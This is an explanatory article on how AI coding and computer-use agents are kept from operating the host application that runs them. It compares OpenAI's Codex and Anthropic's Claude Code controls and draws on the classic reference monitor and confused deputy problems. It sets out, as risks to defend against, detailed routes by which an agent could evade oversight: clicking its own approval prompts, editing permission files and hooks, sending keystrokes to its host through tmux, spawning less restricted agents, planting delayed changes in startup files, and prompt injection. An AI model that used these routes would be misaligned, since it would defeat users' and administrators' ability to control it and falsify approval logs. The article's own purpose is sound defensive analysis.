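# Restricting AI agents from operating the application that runs them

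## Agents that use a computer and the application that runs them

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop in which it chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again. The model produces only text, so an ordinary program has to read that text and carry out the action, such as opening a file or pressing a button. This program is called the host application, or host. Claude Desktop and Claude Code are hosts for Anthropic's Claude models. OpenAI's hosts include the ChatGPT desktop app and Codex, which is also the name of its coding agent.

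Some agents can also operate other programs much as a person would, by looking at screenshots and sending clicks and keystrokes, which is usually called computer use. In autumn 2026, Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork* and OpenAI's *Manage browser and computer use in your Enterprise workspace* both listed macOS and Windows as supported systems. Unless something prevents it, an agent that can click on anything on the screen can also click on the application that runs it. Vendors therefore restrict what an agent may do in that application. In June 2026, for example, OpenAI's *Computer Use*, the Codex documentation page on this feature, ruled out automating Codex itself or terminal apps, on the ground that doing so could bypass Codex's security policies.

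### One action through the loop

OpenAI's *Computer use*, a guide for developers who build their own agents, describes a five-step loop in which the developer's program sends the model a task, receives a list of actions, carries them out in order, returns a new screenshot, and repeats until the model requests no more actions. The model can request a click, a double click, a scroll, a drag, a pointer movement, typed text, a key press, a pause or a screenshot, and the developer's program turns each request into a real event on the machine. OpenAI notes beside one of its examples that this program also has to enforce execution limits and apply the permission rules. Training makes the model less likely to request some actions, but only the program can block an action the model has requested.

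A finished product puts several steps between a request and its execution. Suppose a user asks Codex to repair a failing test, and the agent proposes a command to download a software package it has concluded it needs. The host compares the command with its rules. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* described two layers of these rules in June 2026. The sandbox mode determines what the agent's commands can technically do, and the approval policy determines when the agent must stop and ask. The operating system enforces the sandbox, which limits the files and networks that commands can reach. Codex's default sandbox lets commands write only in the current workspace (the project folder and some temporary folders) and gives them no network access. The download needs the network, so the host holds the command back and shows an approval prompt, which asks the user whether to allow the action.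 If the user agrees, the host runs the command and passes the output to the model, which uses it to choose the next step.

Codex can send an approval request to a reviewing model, which approves or blocks the action in the user's place. OpenAI's reviewer checks for data leaks, attempts to find credentials, lasting damage to security settings, and destructive actions. If the review crashes or times out, the action does not run. Changing the reviewer does not change the sandbox's limits, according to OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese edition of its permissions page.

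The sandbox handles far more actions than the reviewing model does. OpenAI has published a snapshot, which it labels illustrative, of 10,000 actions from its internal use of Codex. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, where actions run without review. The other 720 went to the reviewing model, which denied seven. The agent continued by a safer route in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three. On these figures, anyone who can move the sandbox's boundary can change how nearly all of the agent's actions are treated.

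### What the host holds

The loop depends on a good deal of stored material, and the host keeps it. In the Anthropic and OpenAI products this includes:

- Rules on what the agent may do without asking. Codex stores its default sandbox mode and approval policy in a local settings file called config.toml, according to OpenAI. Users can add lists of apps that the agent may always use, and Claude's users can keep a blocklist of apps for which the host refuses every request.
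- The approval prompts, which appear in the host's own window or in the terminal where the host runs.
- Managed settings, which an organisation's administrator imposes. OpenAI lets administrators set limits that members cannot relax, and a member's approval of an action does not override them.
- Stored instructions. Codex reads standing guidance from files such as AGENTS.md and from packaged "skills", and Claude keeps a memory of how the user works. Text placed there affects later sessions as well as the present one.
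- Credentials. Codex keeps its sign-in details in a file called auth.json, which OpenAI's manual lists beside the settings file, and Claude's host holds connections to services such as Gmail, Google Drive and Slack.
- Permissions from the operating system. On macOS a user must grant Screen Recording and Accessibility rights before computer use can work. The user grants them to the host, or to the terminal app in which the host runs, and the agent acts through them.
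- Logs. Codex can export a record of the sandbox and approval policy in force, of each approval or denial, and of whether the decision came from the configuration or from the user. The export is off until someone turns it on.

An agent that misuses its host application can change whether its next action needs approval, what future sessions will take as instructions, and whether anyone can later reconstruct what happened. No other app on the machine controls all three. If an agent misuses a spreadsheet, it damages that spreadsheet, but the host may still stop the next action and will still have a record of the last one. OpenAI lists managed configuration, constrained execution, network policies and agent-native logs as its controls for running Codex inside the company, and all of these depend on a host that works as its administrators configured it.

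The controls are also easy for a user to reach, and would be just as easy for a program that clicks as a person does. The Codex app puts its permissions selector directly beneath the box where the user types. In the ChatGPT desktop app, as OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* described it in August 2026, the user goes to an ordinary settings page to choose which apps the agent may operate.

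### Tools, commands and clicks

An agent's actions reach the machine through three channels, and a host can supervise them to very different degrees.

The most orderly channel is the structured tool, a named function with defined inputs, such as one that posts a message to a Slack channel. Products call these tools connectors, or MCP servers after the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking models to outside services. The host receives the function name and inputs before the function runs, so it can apply an exact rule. Codex, for instance, always requires approval for a tool labeled as destructive. This rule depends on the tool's author labeling it honestly.

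Shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system, are the second channel. One command can start a program that starts ten others, so it is hard to predict a command's effects from its text, and it is better to restrict what the command can do. Codex runs commands under Seatbelt on macOS and under bubblewrap and seccomp on Linux. These mechanisms restrict a running program, and the restrictions also apply to any programs the command starts. Codex also keeps its own configuration folder read-only in an otherwise writable workspace.

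Screen control, the third channel, is the broadest and the slowest. According to Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI*, Claude Code tries an MCP server first, then a shell command, then a browser extension, and uses the screen only for things that nothing else can reach, such as native apps and simulators. Browser control falls somewhere between structured tools and screen control, and both companies give it separate permissions. A click is hard for the host to assess because the request contains little more than a position on the screen, and whether it saves a document or deletes one depends on what is under the pointer.

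A sandbox on shell commands does not restrict what the agent does by clicking. The operating system applies the sandbox to processes that the host starts for the agent. A click goes to an app that is usually already running outside the sandbox with the user's full rights, and that app writes the file or sends the message. Anthropic says, "Computer use has no sandbox between Claude and your applications." Instead, it offers permission for each app, the blocklist, and a scan for signs of manipulation in what the agent sees. Claude Code also keeps its own terminal window out of the screenshots so that prompts on the screen cannot feed back into the model. Anthropic says that no safeguards are perfect and advises users not to use the feature with banking, health and government apps.

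OpenAI's documentation arrives at the same place by separating three kinds of permission:

| Permission | What it decides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| macOS system permissions | Whether Codex can see the screen and send clicks at all | Which apps it operates |
| App approvals in Codex | Which apps the agent may see and operate | What those apps do to files and networks |
| Sandbox and approval settings | Which files and networks the agent's own commands can reach | What an approved app does when the agent clicks in it |

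The gap is in the last row. If an agent's commands cannot write outside the project folder but the agent has permission to use a text editor, it can use the editor to save a file somewhere else. This will normally work because the editor runs with the user's rights. OpenAI warns that computer use can affect apps and system state outside the workspace, and that changes made through desktop apps may not show up for review until the app has saved them to disk and the project tracks them. A strict sandbox setting is therefore weak evidence about what an agent can do once computer use is on.

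### Checks that a program can reach

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) describes an early version of this problem. It reports the work of a panel that the US Air Force had asked how people with different security clearances could safely share one computer. The panel worried less about outsiders than about a legitimate user who wrote programs and could use them to modify the operating system until it no longer enforced its own controls.

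Its answer was the reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of authorised uses. The list is in effect a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each resource. Each cell gives the permitted kinds of access, such as reading or writing. Anderson set three requirements for any such mechanism. It must be tamper-proof, because a check that others can alter protects nothing. The system must always invoke it, because any program exempt from the check becomes part of the security apparatus and needs the same scrutiny. And it must be small enough to analyse and test completely, since otherwise nobody can know that the first two requirements are met.

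Commercial systems at the time failed on all three counts. Anderson's example was a Honeywell mainframe whose hardware confined each user's program to its own memory but mostly lifted that restriction while the operating system worked on the program's behalf. The operating system then had to do the checking itself, but it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify, and security testers had repeatedly broken into it.

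Agent hosts seem to fall short of this standard. A desktop app with a chat window, a browser and a plugin system is not small, and clicks in an approved app never pass through the sandbox. Anderson observes in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* that nobody can guarantee the integrity of a mechanism that can be altered either by program or by hand, and an agent with a shell and a mouse has both means of altering it. Anderson also states that the reference monitor assumes the system always knows for certain who each user is. An approval prompt relies on the same assumption about whoever presses the button.

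The other old idea is that a user can get a program to use permissions the user lacks. Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, illustrates this with what he calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, the program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, had permission to write in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. The compiler also let users name a file for debugging output, and one user entered the name of the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing data was lost.

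The compiler's code was correct when it was written. In Hardy's analysis, it became wrong when the compiler received its extra permission, because the compiler then had authority from both the user and the system and no way to specify which to use for each file. Tymshare first added a way for programs to switch between two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy came to prefer capabilities, tokens that both identify a file and carry the right to use it. Under that scheme, a user who wants output in a certain file has to hand over a token for it, so users can direct output only to files they have tokens for.

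An agent is in the same position as the compiler. It works with the user's authority, in accounts where the user is already signed in, but the text it reads may come from anyone. This makes prompt injection possible, which OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* describes as hiding malicious instructions in content that a model will probably process, such as a web page, to override its intended behaviour. The user's request and the attacker's instructions both reach the model as text, and the model has no dependable way to distinguish which carries authority. OpenAI also warns that websites may treat the agent's clicks and form submissions as the account holder's own. An attack therefore no longer requires the hostile user of 1972, because a stranger who has never touched the machine can attack through an honest user's agent.

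The host can also be a confused deputy. It has the authority to change its own settings and use its stored credentials, and it does so for whoever operates its window. The central problem in keeping agents away from their hosts is that a check cannot constrain a program that can change the check or answer its prompts. In the earlier example, an agent that could edit config.toml might turn on network access, and later downloads would then need no approval. An agent that could click in the host's window might instead press the button that allows the download. In the second case, nothing in the host would have malfunctioned, and the log would attribute the approval to the user.

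## Operating the host through its windows, a terminal or a second agent

### An agent that answers its own prompt

Suppose that the agent repairing the failing test has requested its download, that the user has switched on screen control, and that nothing keeps agents out of the host's own window. The download could then go ahead without the user:

1. The host draws an approval prompt in its window, showing the command and a button to allow it, and waits.
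2. An agent with screen control requests a screenshot, and the prompt appears in it like any other dialog box.
3. The agent requests a click at the button's position.
4. The host checks whether the agent may operate the app at that position. The app is the host itself and no rule excludes it, so the host sends the click.
5. The operating system delivers the click to the host's window. Unless the operating system or the host can tell a generated click from one made with a mouse, the host takes it for the user's.
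6. The host runs the command and logs an approval by the user.

The agent in step 2 usually cannot be the one that made the request. That agent's loop is paused while the host waits, so the click has to come from something still running, such as a second session or a helper agent. These are common. In November 2026, Anthropic's reference page for Claude Code in the desktop app described a sidebar from which users run several sessions in parallel. An agent working alone could instead change the host's permission mode before making its request, so that no prompt appears. A rule that only kept an agent away from its own pending prompts would miss both cases, so the rule has to keep every agent on the machine away from the whole host.

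Changing the mode can take a single selection. Anthropic's page on Claude Code's permission modes, also from November 2026, describes an option in the prompt for a shell command that approves the command and also switches the session to auto mode, in which a reviewing model takes the user's place. In the ChatGPT desktop app, OpenAI requires the user to enable automatic review or full access on a settings page before either appears in the permissions menu, where the user must still select it. The extra step may slow down a careless user, but it wouldn't stop an agent that can click through the app's pages.

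Anthropic protects its most permissive mode, bypassPermissions, more strongly. The mode turns off nearly all permission prompts, and a session can enter it only if someone enabled it when the session started. In a session started without it, neither a person nor an agent can turn it on by clicking in the window.

### What such an approval is worth

An approval is evidence that a command is acceptable only because the user's answer depends on the command. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user approves 95% of the commands they would accept on reflection and 10% of those they would not. An approval then multiplies the odds that the command is acceptable by 0.95/0.10, or 9.5. If an agent presses the button to get the command through, it approves acceptable and unacceptable commands alike, so the factor is 1 and the odds don't change.

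Real approvals lose value too, because the log records both kinds in the same way. If agents answer a share *f* of the prompts and the user answers the rest, the factor for any one logged approval is

(*f* + (1 − *f*) × 0.95) / (*f* + (1 − *f*) × 0.10).

When *f* is one in five, this comes to about 3.4. An administrator reading the log would have to discount every approval, including the four in five that the user gave.

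All of this holds whatever the agent's reason for pressing the button. It may have been following an injected instruction. For example, a web page about the failing test could tell the agent to install a certain package and accept whatever dialog follows, so that the attacker controls both the request and its approval. The agent may also have pressed the button in pursuit of its task, with no attacker involved. Ordinary computer use involves clearing many dialogs, such as cookie notices and update reminders, and an agent that fails to tell an approval prompt from these will clear it too.

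The cause does matter for detection, because Anthropic's scan for prompt injection cannot catch cases where there was no injection. Blocking all agents from clicking in the host works whether or not there was one.

### OpenAI's ban

According to OpenAI's documentation as of 7 June 2026, computer use in Codex cannot automate Codex itself or terminal apps, authenticate as an administrator, or approve the computer's security and privacy permission prompts. The wording was the same on 26 May. MacRumors' *OpenAI's Codex Can Now Use Your Mac Even When It's Locked* (2026) had summarized the same limits a few days before that.

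Elsewhere on the page, OpenAI recommends computer use for changing app settings that require clicking through menus. The host's settings page fits that description, but the ban excludes it. Users can approve an ordinary app for one task or choose "Always allow", but OpenAI presents the four limits as things the feature cannot do.

The two restrictions on macOS's own prompts cover requests for Screen Recording and Accessibility rights and for an administrator's password. They follow from the same argument as the self-approval example. An agent that answered these prompts could extend the rights of its host, or of a program it had just written. It would also bypass limits that the host cannot set.

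The rule's present scope is less certain than its wording suggests, because the product has changed. Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Computer Use to Codex App on Windows* reported the extension to Windows on 29 May, but OpenAI's page of 7 June still described a feature for macOS. In July, the Codex app became the new ChatGPT desktop app, which combines Chat, Work and Codex, according to OpenAI's *Moving to the new ChatGPT desktop app*. "Codex itself" used to mean the application that ran the agent, but it could now mean either the whole ChatGPT app or only the Codex part of it. Only the wider meaning covers the settings that control which apps the agent may operate, because those settings belong to the whole application.

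OpenAI's August 2026 guide to computer use in the new app mentions neither terminals nor the host, and its November article for enterprise administrators neither repeats nor withdraws the ban. The June text is therefore the newest explicit statement found. The ban is probably still in force, since OpenAI has announced no change and its reason for the ban still applies, but this is an inference for Windows and the merged app.

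In November 2026, OpenAI let administrators allow or block individual apps for computer use and choose what happens to apps that match no rule. If several rules match, a block takes precedence. An administrator could block terminals and the ChatGPT app, or block everything except a few apps. The rules identify a Mac app by its bundle identifier, a name built into the app. For most Windows programs, they use the verified publisher and product details. OpenAI notes that a filename alone is not enough, so a renamed copy of a terminal would still match.

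### Why terminals belong with the host

A terminal is a window where a person types commands for the computer to run. Like other desktop apps, it runs outside the agent's sandbox. The download in the example needs approval when the agent requests it as a command through Codex, but it would not need approval if the agent typed the command into the Mac's Terminal app.

Hosts such as Codex and Claude Code can also run in a terminal window, and an agent that controls that window can answer the host's approval prompts. From any other terminal window, the agent can start a second copy of the host with looser settings or open the first copy's settings file in an editor. A ban on operating the host would therefore achieve very little if the agent could still use terminals.

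Deciding what counts as a terminal is harder. An IDE (integrated development environment, a program for writing and testing code) normally has a terminal panel. Claude's desktop app has one too, which opens in the session's folder and shares the agent's environment. Anthropic puts IDEs in the same category as terminals. OpenAI's June text mentions only terminal apps, so it is unclear whether it covers an IDE such as VS Code.

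### Anthropic's warning and its click-only limit

Anthropic lets the user decide whether Claude may use a terminal, but limits what that approval allows. In October 2026, Anthropic's page on computer use in Claude Code described a prompt that appears when Claude first needs an app in a session. The prompt lists the apps, any extra permissions such as clipboard access, and how many other apps the host will hide in the meantime. For terminals and IDEs, it adds the warning "Equivalent to shell access". Finder (the Mac's file manager) and System Settings have their own warnings. Anthropic says these apps "aren't blocked" and leaves the user to judge whether the task warrants the access.

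Even after approval, Claude's control depends on the type of app. It may view browsers but not click or type in them. In terminals and IDEs it may click but not type, and in most other apps it has full control. Trading platforms are view-only in Claude Code, while Anthropic's page for Cowork, its product for general office tasks, lists them among the apps blocked by default. Users cannot change these levels of control.

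Anthropic's practical reason for these restrictions is that they steer Claude toward the dedicated tool. A Claude agent that needs to run a command has to use its shell tool, where the host's rules and sandbox can apply.

| | OpenAI, Codex, June 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Code, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The host's own window | No automation | Left out of screenshots in the terminal version |
| Terminals | No automation | Warning, then clicks without typing |
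| IDEs | Not named | Same as terminals |
| Browsers | Allowed after approval | View only |
| System settings and prompts | No administrator login, no approval of security or privacy prompts | Warning before approval of System Settings |

Both companies prevent an agent from typing commands into a terminal window, but they differ on whether it may view the window and click in it.

That difference matters to people who build software for terminals. Many such programs fill the whole window with panels and menus. Codex can run one through its shell and read the output as text, but under the June rule it cannot look at the program in a real terminal window to check whether panels overlap. Claude can look, but it cannot press keys there, and most of these programs work mainly from the keyboard, so it cannot test them fully. Developers who make terminal apps or agent hosts lose the most under OpenAI's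 rule, because it bars Codex from the product they want to test.

In return, OpenAI's users never have to judge a warning. Anthropic's users see a warning when they want the task to continue, and their approval normally lasts for the rest of the session. Anthropic shortens this to 30 minutes for sessions started by Dispatch, a feature that takes tasks from the user's phone. The user may be far from the screen during these sessions.

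Click-only control also protects some windows better than others. It works well for a terminal unrelated to the host, because a command has to be typed before it can run. But in an IDE, an agent can still click buttons that run code, and when the host works inside an IDE or a desktop app, its approval prompts may be buttons too. Any window that shows the host's own prompts should therefore be closed to both clicking and typing, as OpenAI's rule requires. An exception would benefit users almost not at all.

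Both policies depend on the host recognising terminals. An unfamiliar program with a terminal panel could fall into Anthropic's catch-all category and receive full control. OpenAI's ban has the same weakness if it works from a list of known apps.

Between June and October 2026, Anthropic left its warnings and the click-only tier unchanged but made the rule on competing sessions stricter. Only one Claude Code session at a time can control the screen, and it holds a lock while it does. In June, a session gave up the lock when the user pressed Esc to stop it, but by October it kept the lock until the session ended. The lock prevents two agents from using the pointer at once. It does not stop the session that holds it from clicking on a prompt raised by another session, so that protection has to come from the limits on apps.

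Claude Code intercepts Esc key presses so that an injected instruction cannot use them to dismiss a dialog.

### Reaching the host through another app

The blocklist in Claude's desktop app stops Claude only from controlling listed apps directly. Anthropic cautions that Claude may still affect a listed app through actions in an allowed one. The Cowork page gives the example of a link in an email, which may open Chrome even if the user never gave Claude permission to use it. Anthropic says it can keep Claude from seeing the Chrome window but cannot stop the link from opening. The terminal version did not yet have the blocklist in October.

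The same could happen to a host. Desktop apps commonly accept links, shared files and notifications from other apps, and an agent may have permission to use those other apps. A rule about which windows the agent can click in does not cover input that arrives this way. The host can treat such input as a draft for the user to confirm, and should not carry it out as though the user had typed it.

An agent with a shell can also type into some windows without using the screen. Many developers run terminal programs under tmux, which keeps sessions alive in separate panes and lets other programs send keystrokes to them. Agents have good uses for this, such as starting a server in one pane and checking on it later. But if Claude Code is running in a pane, the agent could use a shell command to send keystrokes to Claude Code, its own host.

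Claude Code's reviewing model, which Anthropic calls the classifier, blocks such keystrokes by default. Anthropic says the model classifies them as "Claude changing its own permissions or oversight", a judgment based on what the keystrokes do. A check based only on the type of action would classify them as a routine shell command, since they involve no protected file or click.

How much protection this gives depends on the permission mode:

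- In auto mode the classifier reviews the command. Since version 2.1.283 this has been the built-in starting mode for interactive sessions in the terminal and in VS Code.
- In Manual mode the user sees the command in a prompt and has to notice that the pane it names is the host's.
- In bypassPermissions mode neither the classifier nor the user reviews it.

Auto mode also has a gap. Claude Code applies the user's allow rules before it consults the classifier, so a user who had already approved tmux commands could unintentionally exempt this one from the classifier's review. Claude Code reduces the risk by suspending the broadest rules when a session enters auto mode, including those that allow every shell command and those that let the agent start other agents, but narrow rules stay in effect. The classifier is a model, so it will also sometimes make mistakes.

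### Starting a less restricted agent

An agent that cannot loosen its own host's settings might start another agent under a host with looser ones. The second host applies its own approval rules, and the first host checks only the command that starts the second agent. If that agent is launched inside the sandbox, it stays confined to the sandbox, but if it is launched outside, it has the user's full rights.

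By default, Anthropic's classifier blocks the launch of an autonomous agent that would run without human approval or without a sandbox. The rule also covers other companies' agents and evaluation software that runs agents with approvals and isolation turned off. Including other companies' agents is sensible because they can do the same damage.

Claude Code also has fixed checks that do not rely on a model's judgment:

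- On Linux and macOS it refuses to start in bypassPermissions mode with administrator rights, unless it recognises that it is in a sandbox.
- It refuses to start a background session in that mode until a user has accepted the mode's warning or an administrator has recorded acceptance in managed settings.
- Its cloud sessions ignore a request for the mode in a repository's settings file, so a downloaded project cannot turn off approvals there.

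Even in bypassPermissions mode, Claude Code normally asks before a command deletes something critical, such as the user's home directory. A user can turn off this last prompt by setting a variable when the program starts. The variable has no effect in a session that another Claude Code session starts from its shell tool, even if the command that starts the inner session sets it. Anthropic warns, "Don't rely on this nested-session limit as a security boundary."

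Anthropic does not explain the warning on that page. A likely reason is that the inner session has to detect that it is nested from its surroundings, which the outer agent partly controls. The limit should still catch accidents, such as a script that starts a second session with settings copied from elsewhere. To stop an agent or an attacker that is trying to get past the limit, the user needs a barrier around both sessions, such as a container, which isolates programs from the rest of the machine. Anthropic advises setting the variable only in an isolated environment that contains nothing the user needs to keep.

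### Delegating to subagents

Most agents that start other agents do so for ordinary reasons. A subagent is a helper that an agent starts within its own session, for example to search a codebase and report back. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's built-in subagents inherit the parent conversation's permissions, with further restrictions on their tools. Delegating to one therefore gives an agent no new permissions, but the subagent also inherits any permissions that are too broad.

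In auto mode, Anthropic's classifier reviews a subagent's work at three points:

- Before the subagent starts, the classifier reads the task description and can block a task that looks dangerous.
- During the work, each action goes through the same sequence of checks as an action by the parent. Claude Code ignores any permission mode written into the subagent's definition, so the file that defines a helper cannot give it a looser mode.
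- After the work, the classifier reviews what the subagent did and its final report before the parent reads the report.

Reviewing only the task description would not be enough. A harmful job can be split into tasks that each look harmless, and a subagent can start with a legitimate task and then read a page containing injected instructions. The review of each action partly covers both cases because it examines what the subagent tries to do.

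The review at the end is weaker than the review of actions. If the classifier flags the work, Claude Code still delivers the report, with a security warning at the top. If the classifier is unavailable, Claude Code delivers the report with a note that the parent should verify the work. By contrast, when Anthropic's servers are reviewing a session's actions and return no verdict on one, Claude Code denies that action. This difference is defensible, since a report is only text and the classifier still reviews what the parent does next. But the parent is also a model, and the host cannot guarantee that it will heed a warning above a persuasive report.

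### Teams and messages between sessions

Claude Code also has agent teams, an experimental feature that is off by default. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes each teammate as a full, independent session that works alongside a lead session. Claude can start a teammate without asking the user to confirm. When teams are on, any subagent that Claude names normally starts as a teammate, so a team can form without the user asking for one.

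Teammates start in the lead's permission mode. If the lead runs without permission checks, Anthropic notes, so does every teammate. The exception is dontAsk, a strict mode in which the host refuses anything that would otherwise need a prompt. Teammates do not inherit dontAsk, so a teammate may ask the user for something the lead's session would have refused. Teammates' prompts appear in the lead's session, where the user answers them. Because that window collects prompts from several running agents, it is more important that none of them can operate it.

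If a team's lead is in plan mode, a new teammate may only read until it has submitted a plan. Claude Code then approves the plan as soon as it arrives, without review by the lead. This approval marks the end of planning but, by the earlier calculation, leaves the odds that the plan is good unchanged. Anthropic describes the automatic approval as a designed exception, and it is tolerable because the teammate's edits and commands still go through the ordinary permission checks.

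Sessions can also message each other, so an agent that has been denied an action might ask a session with wider permissions to carry it out. The second session would then be a confused deputy, using its authority for a sender that lacks it. Anthropic's rules bar a teammate from approving a permission prompt or consenting on the user's behalf, and from passing a denied action to another teammate to get around the check. Claude Code labels each message as coming from another Claude session and not from the user. In auto mode, the classifier also reviews messages before delivery and disregards an agent's claim that the user has approved something.

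The desktop app lets Claude list the user's other sessions, read their activity, send them messages, and archive them. Anthropic says the app quotes each incoming message and names the session that sent it, and that the receiving session follows its own permission settings when it acts on the message. The user can block these messages for a session. Claude needs the user's approval to archive another session in most modes, but not in auto and bypassPermissions modes.

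These rules protect a receiving session only if it has working permission checks. A session in bypassPermissions mode has almost none, so it could act directly on a message from elsewhere. By default, Claude Code holds messages sent to such a session from the user's other sessions until the user approves them. It delivers a message without asking only if the sending session itself reports that it is also bypassing permission prompts.

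## Changing the host through settings files, extensions and startup scripts

### Files that other programs follow

An agent can change its host without using the graphical interface, because the host stores most of its settings in files. If a failing test needs to download something, for example, the agent could edit config.toml to allow network access, and that edit would look much like the others it makes while fixing the failure.

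A developer's machine holds many files of this kind, which some program reads later and acts on:

| File | Program that follows it | When a change usually takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Permission rules and starting mode | The host | At the next action or in the next session |
| Tool-server list, such as .mcp.json | The host, which connects to the listed servers | In the next session |
| Hooks in the host's settings | The host, which runs them as commands | At the next matching event after the host loads them |
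| Extension code | The host | At once if the host watches the folder, otherwise at the next start |
| Git hooks | Git | At the next commit or similar operation |
| Editor settings, such as .vscode | The editor | When the user next opens the project, or sooner |
| Shell startup files, such as .bashrc | The shell | When the user next opens a terminal |
| Package-manager settings, such as .npmrc | The package manager | At the next installation |

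A hook is a command that a program runs automatically at a fixed point. According to Anthropic, a hook in Claude Code can run before each tool call, and its output can block the call, force an approval prompt or skip the prompt. An agent that could write such a hook could remove many of its own approval prompts without clicking on anything.

The sandbox does not fully contain changes like these because it restricts the agent's commands only while they run. The file remains afterwards, and the program that reads it often runs outside the sandbox. If an agent confined to the project folder could write a Git hook there, Git would run the hook with the user's full rights the next time the user committed from an ordinary terminal. Git would then be a confused deputy like Hardy's compiler, except that the agent would have left its instructions in a file for a program with more authority to read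 later.

### Why delayed changes are hard to notice

Some changes take effect immediately. When a user adds or removes a rule in Claude Code's permissions dialog, the change applies from Claude's next tool call. Anthropic explained in November 2026 that Claude Code also reloads and runs extension code from certain folders as soon as a file there changes.

Other changes take effect only later. A new starting mode applies only to the next session. If a user deletes a setting that blocks reads outside the working folders, the block stays in force in each running session until the user restarts that session. A line added to a shell startup file does nothing until someone opens a new terminal, which may be days later.

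A delayed edit takes effect in a later session, or in a program that has no agent in it, so a user watching the session in which the edit is made sees no change in the agent's behaviour and keeps getting the same prompts. If Codex's log export is on, the log can correctly show that an automatic approval came from the configuration, but the entry doesn't show who wrote the configuration. Edits in the home directory also don't appear when the user reviews the project's changes in Git.

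A rule that an agent adds to a settings file can look like one of the user's own. When a user chooses not to be asked again about a command, Claude Code saves a rule in settings.local.json that applies to future sessions throughout the repository. A rule the agent added there would be easy to miss among a dozen saved approvals.

Claude Code also stores some of the user's consent in files. If the user accepts the bypassPermissions warning, Claude Code records this in the user's settings file so that later sessions skip the dialog. Another file in the home directory records which project folders the user trusts. An agent with write access to these files could record consent that the user never gave.

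### Read-only folders in Codex

According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, as of June 2026, Codex makes a project's .git, .codex and .agents folders read-only, along with everything inside them, even when the agent can write to the rest of the project. The .git folder holds the repository's history, Git settings and hooks, and .codex holds the project's Codex settings, hooks and rules. In some repositories, .git is a file that points to a Git directory elsewhere, and Codex makes that directory read-only too.

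The operating system keeps the protected folders read-only as part of the sandbox. On Linux, according to OpenAI's *codex-linux-sandbox*, Codex first makes the whole file system read-only, then makes the workspace writable, and finally makes the protected folders read-only again. A sandboxed command that tries to write to those folders fails, whichever program does the writing.

The restriction gets in the way of ordinary work because Git has to write to .git. When OpenAI introduced it, the company said that git commit would fail by default and that Codex would have to ask for permission. OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* still described this in June 2026, and explained that approval lets the commit run outside the sandbox. Any Git hooks then run outside it too, so it matters that the agent could not edit the hooks in .git beforehand.

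Codex's list of three protected folders can be short because the sandbox already blocks writes to most of the machine. A file such as .bashrc normally sits in the home directory, outside the workspace, where a sandboxed command cannot write. The list only needs to cover sensitive files inside the area where the sandbox allows writes.

Users who write their own permission profiles can lose some of this protection. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Permissions*, the page for this beta feature, advised them to extend a built-in profile instead of starting from scratch. A profile that extends the standard workspace profile keeps `.codex` read-only unless the user explicitly overrides that.

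### Claude Code's protected paths

Claude Code has a much longer list, and the outcome of a write to a listed path depends on the permission mode. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* gave these outcomes in September 2026:

| Permission mode | What happens to a write to a protected path |
|---|---|
| Manual and acceptEdits | Claude Code asks the user |
| Plan | The classifier decides if auto mode is available during planning, otherwise the user does; sessions that can enter bypassPermissions allow the write |
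| Auto | The classifier decides |
| dontAsk | Claude Code refuses |
| bypassPermissions | Claude Code allows the write |

The difference is clearest in acceptEdits mode, which lets Claude edit files in the working folder without asking. Claude can change the failing test this way, but a change to .mcp.json in the same folder still prompts the user for approval.

In May 2026, Anthropic's *Configure permissions* warned that bypassPermissions allowed writes to five folders: .git, .claude, .vscode, .idea and .husky. By September the full list had grown to ten folders and 37 file names, and by November Anthropic had added several more entries.

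Anthropic said in September that it aimed to prevent accidental damage to repository state and to Claude's own configuration. That explains why .git and .claude are on the list, but not .bashrc and .npmrc, which belong there because they control programs that run outside the agent's session. A shell runs its startup file whenever the user opens a terminal, so a command added there runs as the user, without the host checking it. The startup file can also set variables that Claude Code reads when launched from that terminal, including some that turn off safety prompts.

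Package-manager settings determine where a program such as npm gets its packages. The agent in the running example has a legitimate reason to install a package, and the user may well approve the installation. If the agent had already changed .npmrc to name a different source, the approved command would fetch something else. In Anthropic's auto mode, the classifier adds a second protection by blocking changes that point a package source at an outside host that doesn't fit the task.

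Similar reasoning applies to settings for build tools, editors and development containers, and to .husky, where many JavaScript projects keep their Git hooks. The three folders Codex protects don't include .husky, so Codex users have more reason to check changes to those hooks before approving a commit.

The November additions mostly concern how settings reach Claude Code. They include its stored copy of an organisation's managed settings and any settings, tool-server or agent file that the user named at startup. Without the protection for files named at startup, if a user started Claude Code with a settings file from an ordinary project folder, the agent could edit that file as if it were source code.

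Neither company's list includes the main instruction files, AGENTS.md for Codex and CLAUDE.md for Claude Code. Agents often have good reason to update them, for instance after a build command changes. Anthropic says that instructions in CLAUDE.md affect what Claude tries to do but not what Claude Code allows. This is true of fixed rules, but in auto mode the classifier also reads CLAUDE.md, so editing the file could influence the classifier's decisions. Users of auto mode should probably review edits to CLAUDE.md as they would changes to settings.

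### Extensions that the agent wrote

Claude Code can write extensions for itself, which Anthropic calls mods. If a user asks for one, Claude saves it in a folder called dev-mods, which has been on the protected list since November. Any folder from which the user loads an extension at startup has also been on the list since then, because Claude Code reloads and runs a mod's code there when a file changes.

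This code deserves more protection than most because a mod can take part in permission decisions. After any hooks have run, an installed mod can answer the question of whether a tool call may go ahead. How far its answer counts depends on the account and the machine:

- If the machine has managed settings, or the session uses a Team or Enterprise login, the user's deny rules, ask rules and blocking hooks hold by default even if a mod approves the call. The organisation can change this for deny rules.
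- Otherwise, a mod can approve a call that a deny rule refuses or a hook has blocked.

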